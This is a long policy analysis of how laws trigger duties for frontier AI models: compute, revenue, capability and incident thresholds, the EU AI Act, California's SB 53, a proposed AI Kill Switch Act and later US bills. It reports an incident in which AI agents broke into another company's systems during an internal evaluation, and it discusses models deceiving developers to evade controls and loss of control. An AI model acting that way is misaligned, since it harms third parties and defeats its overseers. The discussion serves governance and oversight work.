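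## How can a rule written now cover systems that do not exist yet?

Legislators can cover future AI systems by writing a trigger into the law, meaning a measurable condition that brings a duty into force. Laws and bills on frontier AI use four kinds of trigger: training compute, money, measured capability and incidents. The choice of trigger affects how early a duty can begin. A developer knows its computing budget before training starts, but it can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists, and revenue and accidents mostly come even later.

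### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a model learns from data. Under the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. That puts the model in a class with "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. This count includes fine-tuning and other later training as well as the original run.

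A developer can calculate the total computing used to train its model, usually in advance. Companies allocate computing resources well before a large training run, according to Recital 112 of the EU Act (reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman). They must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks after a model meets the condition, or after they learn that it will. Outsiders need records from the developer or from the cloud company that supplied the chips. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites a proposal by Heim and colleagues to have cloud companies keep those records and carry out checks.

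Compute is fairly easy to count but only loosely related to harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls it a very imperfect proxy for risk, because it stands in for a model's capabilities, which are themselves an imperfect guide to the harm a model might do. The paper accepts compute as a basis for regulation but advises against letting it decide high-stakes questions directly. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) lists "initial filter" among compute's functions, meaning that it picks out models that deserve a closer look.

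The EU roughly follows this advice. A company can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. SB 53 has neither exception, so it doesn't cover a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, however capable the model is.

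Models can also gain ability after training. A developer can spend more computation on inference, which is the running of a trained model, by letting the model reason for longer or attempt a problem many times. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could make a model trained below a threshold as powerful as one above it. As an illustration, Ansari suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in a model that uses heavy inference. Neither the EU nor the Californian threshold counts that extra computation.

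Many techniques for using more inference eventually stop improving results, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* doubts that a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, could make good use of 100,000 times as much inference. Inference therefore makes a training threshold less effective, but nobody can say in advance by how much.

### How a compute threshold ages

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the size of this saving the compute efficiency gain. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a capability that once took *C* operations takes *C*/*g*^*t* after *t* years.

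Suppose training a model takes 10^26 operations today, which is California's threshold. If algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year, a developer can match that model two years later with 10^26/9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, operations. At 6 times a year, the developer needs 10^26/36, or about 2.8 × 10^24, which is well below even the EU's threshold of 10^25. The number of operations needed falls from California's threshold to the EU's in about 25 months at the slower rate and about 15 months at the faster.

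*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the slower rate. It used more than 200 language model evaluations from 2012 to 2023, on two standard text collections, and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months. That is a gain of 2.8 times a year, which people usually round to 3. The 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to a gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year.

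The rate of 6 times a year comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. To separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, they needed to know how much extra compute helps when the training method stays the same. They had enough data for only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama. The estimates from two families were about 4 and 5 times a year, while the estimate from the third was 20. The full range was 1 to 50 times a year. At the bottom of that range, a compute threshold keeps covering the same level of capability, while at the top, a capability that took 10^26 operations to reach takes 4 × 10^22 two years later.

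Other estimates do little to narrow this. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also arrives at about 3 times a year, but from the falling price of running models, not training them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, measures how quickly later developers match a capability level with less compute. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the result depends mainly on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose makers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. That is a reasonable objection if the aim is to measure average progress. But catching up is what matters to a regulator, and when the leading model is inefficient, other developers have more room to match it while staying below the threshold.

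Algorithmic progress may not happen at a constant yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains at 2023 scale, counted logarithmically, to a single change, from an older network design, the LSTM, to the Transformer. At small scales, the total gain from everything it tested was only about 7.9 times. A threshold could therefore work for several years and then become obsolete because of one discovery.

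Automated AI research might bring such discoveries sooner, but its effect on thresholds is uncertain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that past improvements have mostly favoured large training runs, so better algorithms would not yield unlimited advances until developers had the compute to use them. It adds that an AI system told to improve itself on a fixed amount of compute might find methods that suit small runs. Such methods would let developers train capable models while staying below a compute threshold.

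Thresholds also become too broad as companies spend more on training, because ordinary new models pass a level that only the leading ones once reached. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Raising it would relieve those developers, but it would also exempt more of the small, efficient models that now match earlier frontier models.

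Both laws mainly aim to keep singling out the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this as the purpose of updating, and SB 53 calls for reviews with a similar aim. As a result, a capability that justified regulation when it was rare can drop out of the rules as it becomes cheap and common. California's legislators anticipated this in their findings, which accept that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

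### Money

Revenue thresholds mostly protect small companies from paperwork. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Tax authorities and auditors already check revenue, so officials can verify it more easily than anything else on the list. But revenue is a poor sign of danger, because a company funded by investors may train a very capable model before it has sold much, and a developer that gives its models away may never reach $500 million.

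The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Congress as H.R. 9917 by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, combines a cost threshold with a revenue threshold. It would cover systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices, as determined by the Secretary of Homeland Security, if the company also earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous year. Officials would still need the developer's records, because compute cost is the number of operations multiplied by a price. They would also have to decide whether "developed" includes failed experiments as well as the final training run.

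A fixed dollar figure goes out of date sooner than a fixed number of operations, because operations get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an estimate that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If algorithms also become 3 times as efficient each year, a capability that costs $100 million now would cost about $6.6 million in two years. The bill also doesn't specify which date's prices to use when valuing computation. If officials use current prices each year, a system whose computation was worth $110 million could be valued at $85 million a year later and no longer be covered, even though neither the system nor the law had changed.

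### Measured capability

Regulators could instead test what a model can do. The EU Act's underlying condition is high-impact capability, which evaluators assess with technical tools and benchmarks, and the Act uses compute as a shortcut for identifying it. Executive Order 14409 also relies on a classified test of cyber skills. Capability triggers have a clear advantage over compute triggers because they cover any model that passes the test, whatever its size.

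Capability thresholds depend on good tests and on access to the model. Developers can run tests themselves, but a government that wants to check the results needs the model or a trusted evaluator who has it. Ho, Denain and colleagues warn that scores can also depend heavily on the instructions a model receives, the software around it and the amount of computation it may use to produce an answer. A developer hoping to stay below a threshold could test less thoroughly. The researchers also observe that models reach the top of most benchmarks within years or even months, after which the benchmark can no longer distinguish a strong system from a much stronger one.

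Nobody can run expensive tests on every model, so a regulator will probably have to use compute, or something equally easy to measure, to choose which ones to test.

### Incidents and the AI Kill Switch Act

Incident triggers apply once something has happened, so they don't require forecasts. SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

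The company usually learns of an incident first, so verification depends on victims, employees and anyone else who noticed it. California also lets members of the public file reports. Models with downloadable weights are harder to cover. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that a developer cannot observe what happens to a model after releasing its weights. The commentary, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June.

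The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to report covered incidents within 15 days and to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or shut it down. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of those three actions, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. Penalties for defying an order could reach $20 million a day.

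Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but they probably had broader concerns in mind. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) presents the breach as the event behind the bill, but the print on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before the disclosure. In *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*, a statement from his office, Lieu based the case for the bill on AI systems that take actions, such as making financial transactions, instead of only answering questions.

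The bill might well not have covered the breach. The closest fit among its covered incidents is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. But the definition applies only "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI said the breach occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation.

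The bill arguably covers the incident anyway, because it defines red-teaming as structured testing in a controlled environment, and agents inside another company's systems had plainly left any controlled environment. But the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it neither defines nor limits to controlled environments. OpenAI could say that its evaluation was still structured testing even after it became uncontrolled. A court might reject this, since an exclusion meant for laboratory exercises makes little sense when the victim is an outsider, but the wording favours the company.

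SB 53's exclusion for deception is narrower. It covers only behaviour within an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so a model that deceived its developer during a test of hacking skill would not obviously be exempt. Similar wording in the federal bill would exempt an agent that attacks its assigned target but not one that attacks a third party.

The revenue test is more ambiguous. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering systems that a company offers to third parties, and OpenAI had not released the model involved. But the bill applies that condition to the company, and defines "covered technology" only by the cost of computation. If "such technology" means everything a company sells that passes the cost test, OpenAI could qualify through its established products, and an unreleased model could be covered too. If it means a single system, an unreleased model would not be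 covered because it has no customers or previous year's revenue, and any new system would be exempt for at least its first calendar year on sale.

The bill contains a way to fix only one of these problems. Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of a covered company and covered technology every year, so officials could clarify the revenue test. Only Congress could change the definition of a covered incident, which includes the testing exclusion. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

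### Two invented models

Suppose a company used 2 × 10^26 operations, worth $300 million, to build a hypothetical Model A. Last year it earned $2 billion from an earlier chatbot that cost $150 million in computation. The company uses Model A only to write code for its own AI research and has no plans to release it. Two years later, a smaller company with $40 million in revenue matches Model A's abilities with Model B, which it sells in Europe and the United States. At the slower rate of progress, building Model B takes 2.2 × 10^25 operations and costs about $20 million.

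| Rule | Model A, used only inside the company | Model B, on sale two years later |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: more than 10^25 operations | Over the line, but probably outside the Act until the company puts it on the market | Covered, unless the company rebuts the presumption |
| SB 53: more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in company revenue | Covered, with the heavier duties | Not covered |
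| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill): more than $100 million in computation and at least $500 million in revenue from the technology | Covered only if the earlier chatbot's revenue counts | Not covered |

The EU entry for Model A is open to dispute. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, says the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those that companies use for research, development or prototyping before then. But Ansari cites an analysis by Pistillo that concludes the Act also covers AI systems deployed internally, with narrow exceptions. A model that does AI research every working day could be described either as a research model or as a product whose only customer is its developer.

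SB 53 is much clearer. A large developer must describe how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. The law therefore covers Model A even if it is not released, but only because its training was large enough.

Whether the EU presumption covers Model B depends on the rate of progress. At 6 times a year, the model would need only 5.6 × 10^24 operations, and the presumption would no longer apply. The Commission would then have to notice the model and classify it by its capabilities. The company with the fewest resources for safety would have the fewest duties, even though its system had recently been among the most capable in existence.

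### If-then commitments

A developer or legislator can use an if-then commitment to decide in advance what should happen if a model shows a stated capability. The developer then applies a stated safeguard, or holds the model back until it can. For example, a company might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, the company will block such requests and move the model's weights to more secure computers before release. People who disagree about when that capability will appear, or whether it ever will, can still agree on how to respond if it does.

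To work, the commitment must specify the capability, a test for it, what result counts as a pass, and what action to take. Someone other than the developer must also be able to check that the action happened. SB 53 makes part of this a legal duty. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds, how they apply mitigations when a model may have reached one, and how they review both before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company.

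But the companies choose the thresholds and the mitigations. They may also change the framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A developer can therefore lawfully move a threshold that its model is about to reach, as long as it publicly explains why.

The companies also disagree about what federal law should require when an evaluation finds a model dangerous. OpenAI's June framework, according to Khan, would make government evaluation before release mandatory for the most capable models. A dangerous result would lead to disclosure, but the evaluator could not stop the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse deployments of models that fail evaluation.

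### Keeping a rule current

Legislators have three main ways to keep a threshold from becoming outdated. They can delegate the power to change it, schedule reviews, or give the rule an expiry date.

The EU delegated updates to the Commission, which can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new vote on the Act. Article 51 directs it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and mentions algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons. The threshold has still proved hard to change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported a revision. A review was among the Commission's priorities in February 2026, according to *EU Commission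 sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and the text as of 27 July kept the threshold at 10^25. Revising a threshold faster does not guarantee success either, as American export controls on computers showed in the 1990s.

Delegation also has a democratic drawback. Khan warns that a body able to rewrite its own standards is always open to influence from the companies that understand the technology best. American administrative law addresses this by requiring agencies to publish proposed rules, take comments and give reasons, which protects the public but takes time. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the first update of its definitions within 90 days of enactment, leaving little time for these steps.

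California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year from January 2027 and recommend changes to the legislature. The department has to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. These criteria will tend to favour definitions based on compute over those based on capability tests. The department cannot change the definitions itself, so a busy or divided legislature could leave them as they are.

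A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. This forces them to review the rule, but if they cannot agree, it lapses. Under the draft Great American AI Act, deadlock at the end of the three-year preemption would have restored the states' powers, whereas a safety duty that lapsed this way would leave nothing in its place.

### When nobody agrees how to measure the danger

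Loss of control and automated AI research are hard to fit to any of these triggers. Khan argues that neither has an accepted measure, and that even cyber and weapons capabilities lack agreed methods of evaluation. OpenAI's framework would have CAISI develop the methods later with the companies it would evaluate. Khan thinks a duty to monitor something the field cannot define binds nobody until a measure exists. Whoever writes the benchmark will also decide what counts as dangerous, which gives companies influence over the law's content even if Congress writes a neutral statute.

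Existing research supports much of the objection. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested whether their combined capability scale could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress, one possible sign of automated research. On simulated data with moderate noise, it usually detected a doubling of the rate within two or three months, but it also gave a false alarm in 38 percent of simulations with no acceleration. On real data, it showed progress speeding up by a factor of 1.95 in April 2024, just under the researchers' cutoff of 2. They link the faster progress since then to a new type of model that reasons at length before answering. A law that used the same cutoff would have nearly taken effect in 2024 because of an advance made by human researchers.

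The usual answer is that lawmakers can require companies to report before requiring them to meet a standard. Officials can ask a company how much of its research code AI systems write, or how much computing power those systems control without a person's approval, even if there is no agreed measure of automated AI research. They could compare several years of answers before deciding what level should require action. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as starting with structured transparency to build the evidence for later regulation. Khan thinks transparency requirements are the part of OpenAI's proposal that Congress could put into effect soonest, because companies and states have already produced templates.

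This is a good answer for regular reports but a weaker one for incident reports, because a company has to know what counts as an incident. Khan cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. If each company decides what to include and redact in its regular reports, officials may be unable to compare them. Khan recommends a fixed list of contents and a complete, confidential copy for the regulator.

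California's rules on internal use show how hard it can be to turn reports into evidence. Large developers must send the state summaries of their risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, even if nothing has gone wrong. The state must restrict the summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are exempt from public records requests. SB 53 also requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual report, but that report covers incidents and not these assessments. Outside researchers who might develop better measures of loss of control will therefore not ordinarily see the summaries.

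## What would governments need to have in place before a crisis?

For a legal threshold to have much effect, someone in government has to learn that a model has crossed it, judge how dangerous the model is, and have the legal power to act. American officials had little of this in place in mid-June 2026, when they restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to them. The bureau relied on its power to control exports of sensitive technology. Another company had apparently warned the bureau that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

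On paper, the controls were narrower than the worldwide ban on Mythos that Leicht and Phillips-Robins described, although a company that cannot check its users' nationality may have to cut everyone off to comply. The controls also fitted the danger poorly because they restricted access by nationality, so an American criminal who knew the same trick could have kept using the models. Officials acted before the classified testing process in the June executive order had begun. When they lifted the controls, they ended what *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) calls a standoff with effects around the world.

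To handle the next case better, a government would need information about what companies have built, people who can test it, and powers that Congress designed for such cases. It could start on all three without knowing what the next dangerous model will do.

### Building institutions before writing detailed rules

Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, make this into a general strategy. They want governments to "prepare to regulate" by building strong institutions with flexible authority and good information, and to put off the detailed rules until the need for them is clear. They reject leaving AI to the market because companies' fear of scandal is a weak protection when most of the harm would fall on outsiders, as with threats to national security. They also reject the precautionary principle, under which governments restrict a possibly catastrophic technology before the science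 is certain. They argue that this principle starts from ignorance of the risks, so it gives officials little help in choosing what to restrict, and that strict rules may push development to countries with less oversight.

The case for preparing before a crisis rests on five assumptions. First, there is a real possibility of transformative AI within about ten years, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Second, its benefits will probably exceed its risks, especially under sensible governance. Third, nobody knows how or when it will arrive or how best to govern it. Fourth, it will eventually need some governance because it has military as well as civilian uses. Fifth, competent institutions take so long to build that a government that waits for certainty may run out of time.

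The argument rests mostly on the last of these, because anyone who thought officials could assemble a good regulator in three months would have little reason to start early. Some history supports the assumption that lead times are long. The blogger gabsherm points out in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* that Congress drew heavily on recommendations from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission when it passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. The commission had published them nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public. Having a text ready made the law possible, but putting it into practice took longer than passing it. As Khan noted, the government still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after the act passed.

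Spending before a crisis can look cheap even if the crisis is unlikely. The Great American AI Act, the June discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan, would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Suppose the centre would reduce the damage from one serious AI crisis by $30 billion. Three years of funding cost $300 million, so the money is well spent if the chance of that crisis during those years is above 1 percent. The damage figure is invented, and this rough calculation leaves out the possibility that the centre is incompetent or that a later government abuses it.

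Winter and Bullock claim that virtually anything that even marginally improves the odds will be worth its cost. That is too strong, because it would also justify measures whose harms never appear in a budget, such as broad emergency powers. They also say their programme would put only negligible burdens on companies, but it includes capacity for mandatory testing before deployment, which could delay a product for weeks. Their case is much better for staff, reporting channels and definitions that officials can update, because these cost companies little and a later government can choose whether to use them.

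In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because of its sweeping preemption of state laws. This suggests that the strategy rules out federal laws that stop states from acting, since they remove options regardless of what they add at the federal level.

Anton Leicht, who co-wrote the Carnegie analysis of Mythos, is more sceptical about working now on policy for the most advanced systems. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, he expects superintelligence to arrive some years after human-level AI is in wide use. Its effects will depend on technical and political details that are still unknown, so he thinks "much policy work" aimed at it is bound to miss the point. He adds that specific proposals have been easy to misinterpret and have mostly turned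 out not to apply. He thinks legislators will take ideas on that scale seriously only once human-level AI is in wide use, and that specialists will not know enough to write good ones before then.

Leicht would use the time before a crisis to protect the conditions governments need to make sensible decisions. If AI displaced large numbers of office workers, governments might crack down on the technology or adopt social policies they could not sustain. Countries without access to the best models might fall behind, or attack before a rival pulled further ahead. He recommends working on labour markets, widening international access to advanced AI, and building governments' lasting ability to understand AI, partly by getting well-informed people into government jobs.

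Leicht agrees with Winter and Bullock that governments may be too late if they wait for a shock before building the capacity to respond to it. His objection is much stronger against a statute that prescribes in 2026 how a company must build a superintelligent system than against an office that tests models as they arrive, since the office can change its tests. The essays still imply different spending priorities. A testing centre does nothing about unemployment or about countries that lack access to advanced models, and Leicht thinks those problems could wreck AI policy first.

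His claim about timing looks weaker than his point about capacity. He sets aside the case in which AI systems rapidly speed up their own development, but by late 2026 members of both parties were drafting legislation on it. Unless the models of 2026 already count as human-level, politicians became willing to discuss the subject sooner than he expected, whatever the quality of their drafts.

### Learning what companies have built

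Incident reports are the simplest source of information. A company that discovers a serious failure tells an agency within a set time, and officials can then warn other companies with the same weakness or open an investigation. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July set a 72-hour deadline. California's SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act allow 15 days for most cases.

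The definition of an incident matters at least as much as the deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft counted events as incidents even if no one was harmed, so it would have covered near misses that state laws leave out. But unlike the state laws, the draft did not list cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls. Officials worried about loss of control would want to hear about those cases especially early.

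A deadline also helps only after a company knows what has happened. Lau and colleagues report that Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the 16th without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI acknowledged responsibility five days later.

Whistleblower protection gives officials a second route to information when a company does not disclose a problem or has not understood it. The law names an office that may receive confidential information and forbids employers to punish anyone who provides it. Winter and Bullock want employees to be able to report dangers to public safety or national security in this way. Jacob Coxon could give only a general warning in public. A protected channel would let an employee give officials test results or internal messages without publishing them. *Congress moves at tech pace* says that the July FRONTIER Act contained no such protection. Legislators had included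 it in other bills, among them the American Leadership in AI Act, which combined more than 20 earlier proposals and which Broadband Breakfast dates to April.

Access to internal models goes further, because the government no longer depends on someone choosing to speak up. An evaluator works inside the company, tests models before release, reads internal test results and questions staff. An office that saw only finished products would never have examined the prototype behind the July attack.

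The idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies gained powerful supporters that autumn. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, called it one of the most promising suggestions and argued that a law should require monitors at every company. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would give embedded evaluators "employee-like access", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic had already taken many of the proposed steps voluntarily, so a law would make its competitors bear some of the same costs. This gives Amodei a commercial interest in the proposal, but it is not a reason to think the proposal is wrong.

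### People who can test a model

CAISI is the main American body for this work. It began as the AI Safety Institute, which President Biden created through an executive order in late 2023, according to Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026). By May 2026 it had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, CAISI oversees a group called TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), which borrows specialists from the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among other agencies, and can assemble quickly. The tests look for demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, a list that does not include loss of control or automated AI research.

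Government capacity that depends on one president's order is easy to lose. The 2023 order is no longer in force, and gabsherm writes that restructuring left the institute with a narrower mission and that other advisory bodies went dormant or ended mid-investigation. A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but a president could still appoint a director who wanted it to do very little.

Khan argues that a testing requirement works only to the extent that CAISI can test models as fast as companies release them. A shortage of testers delays safe models if the law forbids release until testing is complete, or lets dangerous ones through if the law allows release after a deadline even if testing is unfinished.

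The reserve corps that IAPS requested would ease the shortage in an emergency. Members would keep their ordinary jobs and pass background checks in advance, because the checks can take months and officials cannot skip them when a classified problem arises. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser effort in Congress, where a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus of more than two dozen House members plans to act as a rapid-response body after incidents. The caucus will rely on members' contacts in companies and intelligence agencies, which cannot replace a team that can examine a model.

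Legislators must also decide whether the testers work for the government. Several bills instead propose independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government licenses to examine AI developers. These organisations can pay more than the civil service and expand as demand grows. But Khan points out that this industry would have to start from nothing. With only about five frontier developers to examine, government teams might be faster and more independent.

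Critics press hardest on whether evaluators are independent. An evaluator that needs a company's permission to see its models, or its fees to stay in business, has a reason to be lenient. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* raises this objection to CAISI, which works through voluntary agreements and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. The problem is worse for private auditors. In early December the Super Intelligence Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, so each company chooses its own.

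Supporters of private verification reply that the auditor would not decide what counts as safe. An opinion article, the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, says that under the Obernolte and Trahan bill CAISI would set the acceptable level of risk with other agencies and outside experts. Verifiers would monitor companies continuously and report to CAISI at least twice a year. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the July bill also provided for the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to check the auditors' independence every year. These safeguards make it harder for a company to buy a lenient standard, but they do less to stop an auditor from applying a strict standard leniently. The government would notice that only if it tested some of the same models itself, so it would need its own testers even under a private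 system.

Putting security agencies in charge solves some of this, because the NSA does not depend on fees from AI companies, but it makes the work secret. Some secrecy is reasonable, because if officials published their hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them and attackers could learn from them. That reasoning does not apply to the rules for choosing the June order's "trusted partners", which could give some companies a long head start in repairing their software. One project in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) would reduce the secrecy by adding an independent assessment to the classified one and publishing the criteria for trusted partners.

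### Powers to stop a model

Under licensing, a company must get an official's approval before it releases a model, so an overworked or timid agency blocks every release. An emergency power shifts the burden to the government, because the company may proceed unless an official intervenes. An agency that knows too little to intervene will let every release go ahead.

Licensing can apply to companies as well as models. Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, which is still only a framework, would require every AI company to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Congress would approve any company worth $1 billion or more, and a new authority would approve the rest. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

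One objection to charters on this scale is that regulation protects large companies from small ones. A start-up would need permission to operate, while its established rivals could spread legal costs over billions of dollars in revenue. Developers who give their models away would have no sales to pay for compliance. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* adds the concern that audits and data sharing could expose entrepreneurs' trade secrets.

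The usual reply, and a good one for ordinary start-ups, is to exempt small developers or give them lighter duties. The June draft covered only companies with more than $50 million in gross revenue, and the July FRONTIER Act varied its requirements by developer size. Its Republican cosponsor Scott Franklin said it focused on a "handful of companies", according to the Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

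Exempting companies based on size creates a difficulty for open models. The July bill counted the original training run and any later "substantial modification" towards its threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A small company that downloads a large model and modifies it heavily might therefore be unsure whether it has trained a frontier model. If the law exempts that company, others might be able to copy the modified version before anyone examines it, and an emergency order will not bring the copies back. The exemption works better if someone has already tested what users could turn the original model into.

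Emergency powers could also be misused for political ends. A president could halt the product of a company that had criticised the government, or spare a donor's. Even honest officials could end up serving a competitor's interests, since a competitor will often be the first to notice a flaw in a rival's product and the first to profit from its suspension. In June, officials apparently acted on a warning from another company. Preparing in advance can help people who want to expand state power as easily as those who want to limit it. The surveillance proposals at the core of the PATRIOT Act had been waiting for political support, gabsherm notes, and gained it within weeks of the attacks of September 2001.

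The main defence the bills' supporters offer is narrow wording. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the July FRONTIER Act, emphasises that Commerce would step in only when a catastrophic risk was imminent. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors promise due process and a "targeted" authority for "serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The *Washington Examiner* opinion article describes a different check, in which a judge would decide. If a verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to act. This is slower than an order from a cabinet secretary but harder to use against an enemy.

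The events of June 2026 also show that a government without a power designed for the purpose may use another one. Congress could pass a statute that gives companies clearer rights than Anthropic had under export law. But a president who disliked the statute's conditions could still go back to export controls, unless Congress also restricted their use for this purpose.

### Three bills in late 2026

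By early December, legislators had put forward three substantial proposals for frontier AI. Trahan's office published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service.

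In *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in the newsletter *Transformer*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) find that the bills have a common structure. In each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run an evaluation system for advanced AI, and the government could block dangerous models.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
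| Who may block a model | The government; in the July version, the Commerce Secretary by emergency order | The regulator, because advanced models need approval before release | The Commerce Secretary |
| Automated AI research | Disclosure and audits | No direct limits | CAISI may require limits on growth and a minimum of human oversight |
| State laws | Displaces only weaker ones | Leaves stronger ones in force | Leaves stronger ones in force |
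| Timing | The July version set 180-day deadlines for many rules | Introduced 3 December 2026 | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

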